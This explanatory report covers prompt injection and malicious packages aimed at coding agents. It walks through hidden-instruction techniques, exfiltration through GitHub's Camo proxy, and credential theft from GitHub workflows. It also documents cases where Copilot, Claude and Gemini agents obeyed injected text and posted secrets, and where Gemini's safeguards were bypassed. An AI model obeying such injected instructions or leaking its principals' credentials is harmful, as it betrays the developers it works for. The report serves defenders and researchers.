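# Hidden instructions and malicious packages as threats to coding agents

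## Background: what coding agents read and how they are extended

A coding agent is a language model that reads files and web pages, runs commands and edits code on a user's behalf. Widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and the editor Cursor. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing test", and the agent searches the project, opens the files that look relevant, changes the code and runs the tests to check the change. It usually works with the developer's privileges, so it can reach the source code, the access keys on the machine and often the company's network.

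Strangers write much of the text that a coding agent reads. A GitHub comment, a documentation page or a file in a downloaded folder may contain a sentence that reads like an order. Strangers also write many of the extensions that developers install to give agents new abilities, and those extensions consist largely of instructions. In either case, the agent may follow the stranger's instructions with the developer's privileges. Researchers and security companies documented a series of such attacks in 2025 and 2026, some on products in everyday use.

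### How an agent assembles its context

The language model in a coding agent receives information about a project only through its context, one long text that the agent's software provides. The model continues this text with either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A substantial task takes many rounds, and the context grows with each one.

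In Claude Code, the context begins with the system prompt, which contains Anthropic's core instructions on behaviour, tool use and formatting. Users never see it, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*. Before the user types anything, the software also adds instruction files, notes the model saved in earlier sessions, the names of connected tools and short descriptions of installed skills. The user's request comes next and is often a single sentence. Most of what follows is material the agent gathers itself, including files, web pages and command output. Anthropic notes that some of this content never appears in the terminal, so even a user who watches the whole session sees only part of what the model receives. Newer Claude models accept up to a million tokens (word fragments), far more than anyone would check by hand.

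An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, is a file that an agent reads when it starts work in a folder and treats as guidance. Teams use these files for build commands, naming conventions and other facts they would otherwise have to repeat. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md from the folder where the session starts and from every folder above it, and loads further copies when it works in a subfolder. If it finds no CLAUDE.md at the start, it reads AGENTS.md, a filename that several other agents also use. Anthropic describes the contents as "context, not enforced configuration", so the model may disregard a line, and may choose arbitrarily between two lines that contradict each other. This applies to safety rules too, so a rule that must hold has to be in settings that the software itself enforces. An instruction file written by a stranger enters the context in the same way as the team's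 own.

### Why a model does not reliably separate instructions from data

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads during a task, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The broader term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems.

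Model makers try to prevent this through training. The agent's software labels each part of the context with a role, such as system, user or tool output. Makers train the model to prioritize system instructions over the user's, and the user's over anything in tool output. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) recounts that early models learned to follow instructions but not to choose among them.

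The labels, however, reach the model as tokens in the same stream as the text they mark. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers, or probes, to detect from a model's internal activity which role it assigned to a stretch of text. The training data consisted of identical passages of ordinary web text wrapped in each label in turn, so the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. When a text's style and label disagreed, the model assigned the role that matched the style, so a sentence phrased like a user's request registered as user text even inside a tool label. The probes' measurements also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes showed the least confusion to 70% where they showed the most.

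In a separate test by the same researchers, plain commands in a web page succeeded in 0 to 2% of trials on every model but one. The models were of GPT-5's generation or slightly older. So training does stop the crudest attempts. Ye and colleagues attribute much of this resistance to models recognising familiar attack wording, which would help little against new wording.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models on harmless instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as five ways of capitalising the same field name. Each instruction came from a different source: operator, repository configuration, user, tool result or saved note. An instruction's position often mattered more than the rank of its source. The first of two conflicting lines won between 72% and 95% of the time when both were in one message, but between 23% and 63% when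 they arrived in separate messages. In every Qwen model, a policy at the start of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed it. At most 2.92% of replies in two-way conflicts mentioned or hedged the disagreement. The largest model tested has 122 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may well rank sources better. The low rate of flagging is still a concern, because users would seldom learn that a tool result had overruled their request.

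The same words can be information in one task and an instruction in another, so better labels would not solve the problem. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that calls for sharing project details. If the user has asked for a summary of the inbox, the agent should just report the email, but under a different request the same email implies an action. Coding agents often face this ambiguity. A developer who says "set up the project as the README describes" wants the agent to follow instructions in a file, and a model that never did so would be of little use.

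Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program executes them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is misleading because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data internally and only predicts the next token. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and advises designers to estimate the damage as though the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. For a coding agent that can run commands, that damage includes nearly anything the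 developer's account can do.

### What a person sees and what the model receives

Most software documentation uses Markdown, a plain-text format in which a few symbols stand for headings, lists and links. A site such as GitHub turns the file into a formatted page. The page is the rendered view; the underlying source is the raw text. Here is the raw text of a short README for an imaginary tool:

```markdown
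# Date helper

Converts dates to the ISO format.

<!-- Note to maintainers: the logo moves to the new server in March. -->

Run the tests before you send a change.
```

A visitor to the project's page sees this:

> **Date helper**
>
> Converts dates to the ISO format.
>
> Run the tests before you send a change.

The missing line is an HTML comment, which browsers and Markdown viewers don't display. An agent that opens the file usually receives the raw text, including the comment. Maintainers often write such comments, and this one is harmless. But an attacker can use the same spot for a payload, the instructions or code that do the harm in an attack. Someone who reviews only the formatted page then approves text they have never seen. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *When Skills Lie* that a comment of this kind could influence two models.

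The model may receive different versions of a file even within one product. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code strips HTML comments from CLAUDE.md when it loads the file automatically but leaves them in when the model opens the file with its reading tool.

Hidden content is text that a model receives but a person looking at the normal display does not see. The main kinds are these:

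- HTML comments, which can appear in web pages, in Markdown files and in the comments that people post on GitHub.
- Elements that a page's styling hides. A web page can tell the browser not to display a paragraph, or to place it outside the visible area, and a tool that extracts text from the source without applying the styling will pass the paragraph on.
- Tiny or transparent text, or text in the colour of its background. The browser does draw it, but no reader notices. David C mentions a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it.
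- Metadata, such as the description attached to an image or the properties of a document, which most viewers show only on request.
- Invisible Unicode characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some with no visible shape, for example to control how neighbouring letters join. A series of them can carry a message that displays as nothing at all.

Anyone who opens the source can find a comment or a paragraph hidden by styling, but reading the raw file won't reveal invisible characters unless the editor marks them. The hidden text also doesn't have to contain the whole payload. Greshake and colleagues described short injections that direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Many attacks don't need to be hidden, because people rarely read as far as the four-hundredth line of a log.

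### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

A skill is a folder of instructions, and often scripts, that an agent uses to do a particular task. The instructions are in a file called SKILL.md. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025.

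Skills load in stages. At startup, the agent's software puts only the name and short description of each installed skill into the system prompt. If a request seems to match a skill, the model opens its full SKILL.md, which can point to other files that the model opens as needed. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF documents, the main instructions load when the user asks for something involving a PDF, and a separate file about forms loads only when there is a form to fill in. This saves space in the context, but a reviewer who reads only the description may miss important instructions in SKILL.md or the files it points to. The PDF skill also includes a Python script that the model can run without loading its source into the context, so an agent may execute code that neither the model nor the user has read.

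Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes further features that affect security. Once a skill's instructions enter the conversation, they normally stay for the rest of the session. Skills can be stored in a project's own folder, so a developer who copies a repository may receive skills without installing any. A skill can also name tools that the agent may use without asking permission. For skills inside a project, these permissions take effect only after the user accepts a dialog asking whether to trust the folder. Anthropic advises reading the skills before accepting, since a skill "can grant itself broad tool access". A skill's author can also include commands that Claude Code runs before the model sees the text, so the model cannot decide whether to run them. Administrators can switch this feature off.

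An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. One server might let the agent query a database, and another might let it control a browser. Some servers run on the user's machine, and the agent reaches others over the internet. Whatever a server returns enters the agent's context as tool output, so even a server that isn't malicious can return text written by unknown third parties.

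A plugin is an installable bundle that can contain skills, tool connections and commands for an agent. Until the summer of 2026, each agent maker had its own plugin layout, so authors had to keep a separate package for every agent. Agent Plugins 1.0, an open standard, appeared on 6 August 2026. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) reports that the standard came from GitHub, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, OpenAI, the web company Vercel and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and that Google joined the maintainers the same day. Under the standard, a plugin is a folder with a plugin.json file that gives its name, a subfolder that holds the skills, and an mcp.json file that lists the MCP servers. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) lists VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Amazon's Kiro as compatible at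 launch. It does not list Claude Code, which has its own plugin format.

The standard deliberately covers only how to package a plugin. *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026), written on Google's behalf, acknowledges that it has no permission model, no sandboxing requirement (a sandbox limits what a program can touch) and no check of who made the package. The paper justifies the omission by saying that an editor and a managed company platform should give their users different protections. The Agent Plugins specification does require an agent to reject file paths that lead out of the plugin's folder, but it adds that this rule does not confine a server program once it is running. A malicious plugin that one agent accepts can now be used in several others without repackaging, and the harm it does depends on the controls that each agent's maker has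 added.

Users install skills, plugins and software packages from a registry or marketplace, which is a public catalogue. GitHub's Awesome Copilot marketplace, for instance, is available by default in VS Code and the Copilot applications. Vetting means checking a package or its publisher, and can happen before or after the package is listed or installed. Commit pinning means recording the hash (a fingerprint computed from the contents) of a reviewed version of the code, so that only that version can be installed.

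### How installing a skill differs from installing an npm package

npm is the main registry for JavaScript code, and two decades of experience with registries like it shape how people think about skills. A developer who installs an npm package rarely reads all of it, but does write and review the code that calls it. With a skill, the agent does the calling. It chooses the skill, builds the command from the user's request and from whatever else it has read, runs it and takes the output back into its context. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, make this the central difference. They collected all 48,682 skills that ClawHub, the largest public skill registry, held in March 2026. Only 44.3% contained executable code. The rest were prose, and prose gives a scanner that looks for malicious code very little to work on.

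npm packages and skills both normally run as the user, but they are triggered differently. For most of its history, npm has let packages run their own scripts during installation, whereas Claude Code does not run a skill's installer automatically. But the model reads SKILL.md whenever it invokes the skill, and if that file recommends a risky installation command, the agent may issue it. Li and colleagues found between 6.6 and 22.8 times as many risky install instructions in SKILL.md files as in the installers, so a check that followed npm practice and looked only at installers would miss most of them.

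Skill authors also lack many of the maintenance aids common in older registries, such as files that fix the exact version of each dependency and bots that propose updates. Of the skills whose dependencies Li and colleagues could identify, 49.6% had at least one dependency with a publicly known vulnerability, and most of these were already affected on the day they were published. But input from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

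Plugins raise the same problem of trust. In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, written for the enterprise software company Red Hat, Kapner (2026) warned in August that installing a plugin gives third-party code full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables. Kapner also warned that the marketplace offered no central vetting, code signing or sandbox.

### The attacker's two routes

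An attacker can put instructions where an agent is likely to read them. For example, a developer might ask the agent to look into a bug report that contains the attacker's instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had already identified web pages with invisible text and public code repositories as ways to deliver such instructions. The exposure grows when an agent works inside a workflow, an automated job such as a GitHub Action that runs when something happens in a repository. If the workflow starts whenever anyone opens a bug report, a stranger can start the agent and supply the text it reads, possibly with nobody watching.

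The other route is a package that the user installs. The attacker has to persuade someone to install a malicious package or tamper with one that people already trust. This route gives the attacker more, because a package can include its own code as well as instructions that load again in later sessions. Filters that remove hidden content address the first route, and vetting packages addresses the second, but neither defense is complete.

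Attacks can also combine these routes. Li and colleagues studied skills written by honest authors and assumed an attacker who controlled only outside content, such as a web page. They used a live agent to run 200 skills that their tools had flagged for possible flaws, and the agent executed the planted command in 48.5% of them. It almost always ran the command in its own shell, the program that interprets commands, before the skill started. The command reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0% of the 200, so repairing every skill in the registry would have prevented few of these attacks.

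Attackers mostly want credentials, such as passwords, access keys and the tokens that let one program act for another. On a developer's machine, these are often stored in environment variables (settings that the system passes to programs) or in well-known files. Stealing them also requires exfiltration (sending private data to someone who should not have it), which an agent can also do if it can make web requests. A second aim is code execution. Once the agent has run the attacker's program, the attack no longer depends on the model following the attacker's instructions.

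The third is persistence, access that outlasts the session. Greshake and colleagues foresaw an injection that copies itself into a model's saved memory. Coding agents have several places where an injection could persist, since instruction files and saved notes load again at the start of later sessions. Under the Agent Plugins specification, a plugin that runs a local server also gets a data folder. The agent's software must preserve this folder across updates, so installing a corrected version after a malicious release does not empty it.

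## CamoLeak: hidden comments that steered GitHub Copilot Chat

In June 2025 Omer Mayraz, a researcher at the security company Legit Security, found that an invisible comment on a GitHub page could control the answers that GitHub's assistant, Copilot Chat, gave to other people. Copilot Chat is part of the GitHub website and explains code, bug reports and proposed changes to users. It does not run code by itself, so an attacker who steers it controls only what it looks up and what it writes in its reply, but this was enough to steal private source code. Mayraz published the attack that October in Legit Security's *CamoLeak*. The company sells tools for securing software and gains from such findings, but GitHub accepted this one and changed its product in response.

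### From the comment to another user's reply

A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, with a description by the person proposing it. Anyone with a GitHub account can normally open one on a public repository, so the attacker needed no role in the project. Mayraz first wrote a visible instruction to Copilot in a description, then moved the same words into an HTML comment. Copilot Chat followed the instruction both times. GitHub documents these comments as an official way to hide content, so finding one in a pull request is not a sign of an attack.

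The repository's owner received the usual notification about the pull request. But the notification, like the page, didn't show the hidden comment, so the owner learned only that a stranger had proposed a change.

Mayraz then logged in as a different user, opened the pull request and asked Copilot Chat to explain it. The hidden instructions entered that user's context too. An attacker could therefore target anyone who asked about the pull request, without choosing a victim or sending a message. Explaining a stranger's proposed change is one of the assistant's intended uses.

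Copilot Chat works with the permissions of the person who asks, so that it can answer a developer's questions about the private repositories they can read. In this attack, someone with no access to those repositories wrote instructions that Copilot Chat carried out with the developer's permissions. Security engineers call a program with legitimate authority a confused deputy when someone without that authority gets it to act on their behalf.

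In one demonstration, Copilot Chat recommended a malicious package, with an invented name, to a user who had only asked what the pull request did. In a more serious one, it read one of Legit Security's own private repositories and put the encoded contents in a link, which sent the data out when the user clicked it. Mayraz then removed the need for a click. Copilot Chat retrieved the description of a zero-day vulnerability (one with no fix yet) from an issue in a private project and sent it out while displaying its answer. It also searched the victim's whole codebase for a term that marks Amazon cloud keys and sent out what it found.

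Legit Security reports no use of the flaw by real attackers. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless classifies the case as an incident in which harm occurred. The entry's AI-generated reasoning treats the demonstrations as actual data theft.

### Why GitHub's image restrictions did not stop the leak

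To display an image, a browser contacts the server named in the image's address, and that address can contain almost any text. If a model's reply includes an image whose address contains a stolen password, the browser sends the password to whoever runs the server, even if the reader never clicks on anything.

The weakness was well known by 2025. A year earlier, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Willison had described it in the VS Code version of the assistant and listed ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q among the products already affected. GitHub responded in 2024 by blocking images from domains it did not trust.

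The GitHub website had a similar rule. Its Content Security Policy, a list of the servers from which a browser may load a page's content, excluded images from domains that GitHub did not own. Many projects show images from other sites in their README files, so GitHub rewrites each outside address to point to its own proxy, Camo, and adds a cryptographic signature. When a browser requests the image, Camo checks the signature, fetches the file from the original site and passes it on. A language model cannot forge the signature, so it cannot create a new, working Camo address that contains stolen text. GitHub could reasonably expect this to prevent exfiltration.

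The signature proves that GitHub generated an address, but it doesn't show why a browser is requesting it. An attacker could use the ordinary service to have GitHub sign addresses in advance, then supply them to the model in the hidden comment. Each resulting request had a valid signature and passed the check. The private data was encoded in the pattern of requests, which the attacker could observe from the server that hosted the images. The proxy missed this pattern because it examined each request separately.

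The same reasoning applies beyond images. If a model can choose between several permitted actions and an outsider can see which one it chose, the choice can carry information. A list of approved destinations limits where data can go directly, but it protects less when an approved destination forwards requests to someone else.

In its post, Legit Security gives CamoLeak a severity of 9.6 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a scale from 0 to 10 on which 9.0 and above is critical. It does not say who calculated the score, and it gives no CVE number, the identifier under which public databases list a vulnerability. Some secondary reports use CVE-2025-59145, but that number belongs to a different incident. *CVE-2025-59145 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes an npm package called color-name, into which attackers inserted code for stealing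 cryptocurrency in September 2025.

### What the fix changed

GitHub told Mayraz on 14 August 2025 that it had fixed the vulnerability. According to Legit Security, it did so by disabling image rendering in Copilot Chat completely. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes the change as a ban on using Camo to leak sensitive user information. Both descriptions concern how data leaves, with no mention of how the attacker's words reach the model.

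The distinction matters because only some of the demonstrations needed images:

| Demonstration | What the victim had to do after asking about the pull request | Does disabling images stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a malicious package | Install the package | No |
| Placing private code in a link | Click the link | No |
| Sending out the text of a private issue | Nothing | Yes |
| Searching for cloud keys and sending out the results | Nothing | Yes |

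GitHub thus removed the worst variants, which the victim had no chance to stop. The first two would still be possible if the hidden comment still reached the model. Whether it did is unclear from the published accounts, and Legit Security does not report any change to what Copilot Chat reads.

GitHub knew how to remove such comments. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, notes that GitHub already stripped HTML comments from issues before passing the text to the Copilot coding agent, a separate product that writes code on its own. Trail of Bits published this on 6 August, eight days before GitHub fixed Copilot Chat.

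The best evidence that Copilot Chat later received the same treatment is a post in which GitHub sets out rules for all of its hosted agentic products. One rule is to "attempt to remove any invisible or masked information" before it reaches the agent. The post elsewhere counts Copilot Chat among GitHub's agentic experiences, which implies that the rule covers Chat. But the post's example of the rule is the coding agent, and the word "attempt" leaves open whether the removal always succeeds. The GitHub page that states outright that HTML comments are not passed on is about Copilot cloud agent, which is also a separate product from Chat.

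Reports from 2026 suggest that the rule may not hold everywhere. In February Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, published an attack on Copilot in Codespaces, GitHub's online development environment. When a developer opened a Codespace from an issue, the software immediately gave Copilot the issue's description, including any hidden comment. Orca used this to steal a token that gave control of the repository. The attack sent the token out through an editor feature that downloads files automatically, so a ban on images would not have stopped it. Orca does not say when it ran the tests. GitHub worked with the company on a fix. In April Techzine reported that a hidden HTML comment in an issue had also steered GitHub's Copilot agent, one of several agents on GitHub that leaked credentials.

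Anyone who uses Copilot Chat to review strangers' pull requests should assume that it may read text the page doesn't display. They can check for HTML comments by first opening the raw text of the description, which takes a few seconds.

Removing hidden comments would not have fully prevented the attack, either. Mayraz's first instruction, which was visible, worked as well as the hidden one. Without hidden comments, an attacker would have to put instructions where a reader might see them, which is riskier but still possible. GitHub uses a stricter filter for its cloud agent, which never receives comments from users without write access to the repository. That filter is hard to apply to Copilot Chat, because a maintainer who asks for an explanation of an outsider's pull request wants the assistant to read what the outsider wrote.

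### The earlier finding in GitLab Duo

Legit Security had already found much the same flaw in GitLab Duo, an assistant from GitHub's competitor GitLab. Duo runs on Anthropic's Claude and answers questions about code and merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests. Legit Security reported the flaw on 12 February 2025 and published it that May in *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*. The researchers hid instructions in merge request descriptions, commit messages, issues, comments and source code, and Duo responded to the instructions in all of them. They wrote some of the instructions in invisible Unicode characters and others in white text on GitLab's white page.

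Duo, too, had the permissions of the user who asked. In the main demonstration, a victim asked Duo an ordinary question about a file in a public project. Instructions hidden in that file made Duo fetch code changes from a private project and write them into the address of an image, which the victim's browser then requested from the attacker's server. This attack was simpler than CamoLeak because it didn't have to get around a signing proxy. GitLab ran Duo's answers through a standard program that removes dangerous HTML, but that program allows image tags by default because most web pages need them.

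GitLab's patch stopped Duo from rendering images and forms that point to domains outside gitlab.com. GitLab also acknowledged the prompt injection as a security issue and told the researchers that it had fixed both problems, but Legit Security describes only the rendering change. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* concluded that GitLab had fixed the rendering bug but that the risk remained. GitLab seems to agree, at least about its agents in general, since its product documentation page *Security threats in agentic systems* lists issue descriptions, merge request descriptions and code comments among the places from which malicious instructions reach an agent.

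The patch also resembles the rule GitHub already had when Mayraz started work on CamoLeak. That rule allowed images only from the company's own domain, which is safe as long as nothing on the domain relays requests to outsiders. Legit Security reports no way around GitLab's version, but CamoLeak is a reason to check for such relays. GitHub eventually blocked all images, which is less convenient for users but does not depend on how a proxy behaves.

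Besides blocking hidden instructions and outgoing data, a defender can limit what the assistant can read. According to GitLab's documentation, prompt injection is most dangerous when an assistant has access to sensitive systems, is exposed to untrusted content, and can act without approval. Both companies' fixes addressed the last condition by removing an action that the browser performed automatically. As far as Legit Security's accounts show, neither company reduced the assistant's access. A conversation that began on a stranger's public pull request could still draw on every private repository the reader could open. If the assistant had lost that access while the stranger's text was in its context, the images and links would have had no private data to carry. But it would also have been unable to compare an outside contribution with the company's internal code, which some maintainers would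 miss. The problem persisted after both fixes. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* showed that a crafted issue in a public repository could make another GitHub agent disclose data from the same organisation's private repositories.

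## Coding agents in GitHub workflows: leaked credentials and poisoned releases

CamoLeak worked only if a developer opened a stranger's pull request and asked Copilot Chat about it. An outsider can attack a coding agent in a workflow without any action by a developer, because the agent can start as soon as a stranger posts something. Projects use these agents to label new issues, find duplicates and check proposed changes for security flaws. Several researchers showed in 2026 that an outsider could make such an agent reveal its project's access keys. That February, someone used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent with about five million installations.

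### Why an agent in a workflow is exposed

When a stranger's issue, comment or pull request triggers a workflow, GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, to carry out the steps the maintainers defined. Nobody has to be present while it runs, and few people read the logs afterwards.

When a step in a GitHub workflow runs a coding agent, the maintainers often write its prompt as a template with placeholders for the issue's title, author and text. GitHub fills these in from the issue, so a stranger's text reaches the model in the same user message as the maintainers' instructions. The instruction hierarchy helps little here because it ranks instructions by the type of message they arrive in.

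The job may also hold secrets, the passwords and keys that GitHub stores for a project and passes to its workflows. Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub and sells agents that compete with Anthropic's, points out that GitHub Actions was designed for predictable automation such as testing and deploying software. Unlike a test script, which runs the same commands regardless of what is in a bug report, an agent chooses its commands after reading the report, often in an environment that maintainers set up for scripts. Microsoft found that an attacker who influenced the agent in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's package for running Claude Code in workflows, could steer it towards sensitive files on the runner. The attacker could reach data including the project's Anthropic API key, which the agent uses to call and pay for its model. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code on 5 May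 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Warns Claude Code GitHub Action Could Leak CI/CD Secrets* (2026).

An agent that can propose changes is a risk even if it holds no valuable key. In another of Microsoft's examples, injected text led a bot to open a pull request that added an invisible image tag containing a script to a documentation page. If a maintainer or an automated job had merged it, the page would have sent visitors' login sessions to the attacker.

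Before the attack on Cline, the security vendor Aikido had described the general pattern and reported finding it in real workflows. It listed Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub's AI Inference as affected when a workflow puts strangers' text directly into the prompt. Aikido sells products to counter this risk, but several independent researchers have since confirmed it.

### Comment and Control

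On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, which worked against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The name plays on "command and control", the usual term for the servers attackers use to direct machines they have broken into. In this attack, GitHub took the place of those servers. The instructions arrived in a title or comment, and the stolen keys came back in a comment, a log or a commit, so a firewall that blocks unknown websites would not have stopped the attack.

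Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, a GitHub Action in which Claude looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests. The action copied the pull request's title into the prompt unchanged, according to Guan's account, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026). It also placed no limits on the agent's tools and passed on every environment variable, including the keys. Guan used the title to instruct Claude to run commands and report the output. Claude did so, and the action posted the project's credentials on the pull request as a "security finding". The credentials also appeared in the workflow's log, where an attacker could collect them with less chance of being noticed.

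Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test the other two agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action answers issues and carries out routine coding tasks. Its prompt included the issue's title, text and comments. The researchers used the title and a series of comments to get past the model's safeguards, and Gemini posted its API key in a public comment on the issue.

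When a maintainer assigns an issue to GitHub's Copilot Agent, the agent works on it and opens a pull request with the result. The researchers filed an issue with a harmless visible request and hid the real instructions in an HTML comment. The maintainer saw only the visible request and assigned the issue to Copilot, which put the credentials in a file in its pull request. GitHub had given this agent additional runtime protections against credential theft, but they did not stop the attack.

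| Agent | Where the attacker's text was | Hidden? | What started the agent | Credentials exposed | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | No | Opening the pull request | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | No | Posting on the issue | Gemini API key | $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent | HTML comment in an issue | Yes | A maintainer assigning the issue | GitHub token, Copilot API token, personal access token and a one-time job code | $500 |

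Of the three attacks, only the one on Copilot needed hidden text. Copilot didn't start until a person assigned it the issue, and that person might have refused if the suspicious instructions had been visible. The other two agents started automatically, so the attacker could write the instructions openly, and a filter for hidden content would not have stopped those attacks.

GitHub says a filter keeps HTML comments from the Copilot agent, but one got through in Guan's demonstration. Guan does not discuss the discrepancy, so it is unclear whether the filter missed the comment or was not running at the time.

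All three companies confirmed the findings but made only narrow fixes. Anthropic rated the severity of its flaw 9.4 out of 10 and said that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It added security advice to the documentation and blocked the one command that Guan had used to list the credentials. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that the attack would still work in principle with different wording, though Guan had not attempted a full bypass after the fix. Google added warnings to Gemini's system prompt but did not change its tools. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan supplied evidence from Copilot's code, GitHub reopened the report, called the exposure an architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict that exposure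 further.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported that none of the three companies published a security advisory or a CVE number. Many companies rely on CVE numbers to decide what to update. A project running an old version of the Anthropic action would have had no automatic warning about a flaw that Anthropic considered critical.

The severity score overstates how many projects were open to the attack on Claude. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from a workflow that runs on a pull request from a fork, the separate copy of a repository in which outsiders normally prepare their changes, so the attack needed a project that had overridden this default. Guan says that such projects exist. An agent can't call its model without an API key, so a maintainer who wants outsiders' code reviewed automatically has to make the key available. The default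 doesn't protect an agent that answers issues, because issues don't come from forks.

### From an issue title to an unauthorised release of Cline

Guan's demonstrations ended with stolen keys, and the Cline case shows what an attacker can do with one. Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in editors such as VS Code and on the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude gave the first response to each new issue. Security researcher Adnan Khan found a serious flaw in the workflow later that month and published the details in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026).

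Anyone with a GitHub account could start Cline's agent by opening an issue. The issue's title was inserted directly into the prompt, and the agent could run shell commands. In a copy of the repository, Khan tried a title containing an instruction to install a package before continuing. Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every attempt. The package's installation script ran Khan's code before the model could inspect it.

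Plain commands had almost never worked when Ye and colleagues planted them in web pages, and the models they tested were not much older. Khan's title was part of the prompt, and installing a tool is an ordinary step in a developer's work, which may explain the different result here.

Cline's maintainers had limited the workflow's GitHub token so that it could read code and write to issues but not change code. The only secret the workflow could access directly was an Anthropic API key. However, the workflow shared a cache with the one that published Cline's nightly test versions. Workflows use a cache to store downloaded dependencies and reload them on the next run. On GitHub, every workflow that runs on a repository's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if the maintainers never set it up to use one. An attacker who controlled the issue workflow could replace the stored dependencies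 with altered ones. The nightly workflow would load them a few hours later and run the attacker's code, which could then access the publishing keys.

The keys used to publish the nightly version could also publish the main product. VS Code's marketplace and Open VSX, an independent alternative, tie a publishing key to the publisher, and Cline published both versions under one identity. On npm, both versions of the command-line program belonged to the same package. Khan reproduced only the first step, in which the agent runs a stranger's code, and inferred the rest from Cline's public configuration and earlier research on caches. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes the same chain.

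Khan reported the flaw privately to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up on three later dates, but got no substantive answer. After 39 days, Khan published the flaw. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working keys for npm and Open VSX. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced everything.

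Cline had deleted the wrong npm key. The company had checked an npm management page that listed no active keys, but that page did not show the exposed one. On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used that key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added installation script that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. Likhith (2026), writing for StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for packages and workflows, reports that StepSecurity's system flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline published a clean version and withdrew the bad one about eight hours after the release, by which time npm had counted roughly 4,000 downloads. Some of those were probably by automated systems. The editor extensions, which most Cline users have, were not affected.

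Cline stresses that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that nobody lost any data. StepSecurity calls the installation script malicious. Both descriptions are defensible, since the installation did users little harm but they had not agreed to it. With the same access, the attacker could have published a script that copied every password on a user's machine. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the public copy of Cline's advisory, appeared two days after the release.

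The unauthorised release and the stolen key are certain, but the role of prompt injection is inferred, though some accounts present the case as an injection that reached thousands of developers. The nightly workflow held the stolen key. It failed in an unusual way several times between 31 January and 3 February, leaving traces typical of a cache-tampering tool that Khan had released for research. Khan calls the issue workflow the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Cline explains what an attacker could have done with an issue title but does not publish a title that did it. An injection remains the most likely first step, and nobody has offered another explanation.

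*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a vulnerability that could have let an attacker compromise any repository using the Claude Code workflow, including Anthropic's own. RyotaK, who works for the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, adds that attackers had exploited variants of the misconfigurations in the article before it appeared on 1 June.

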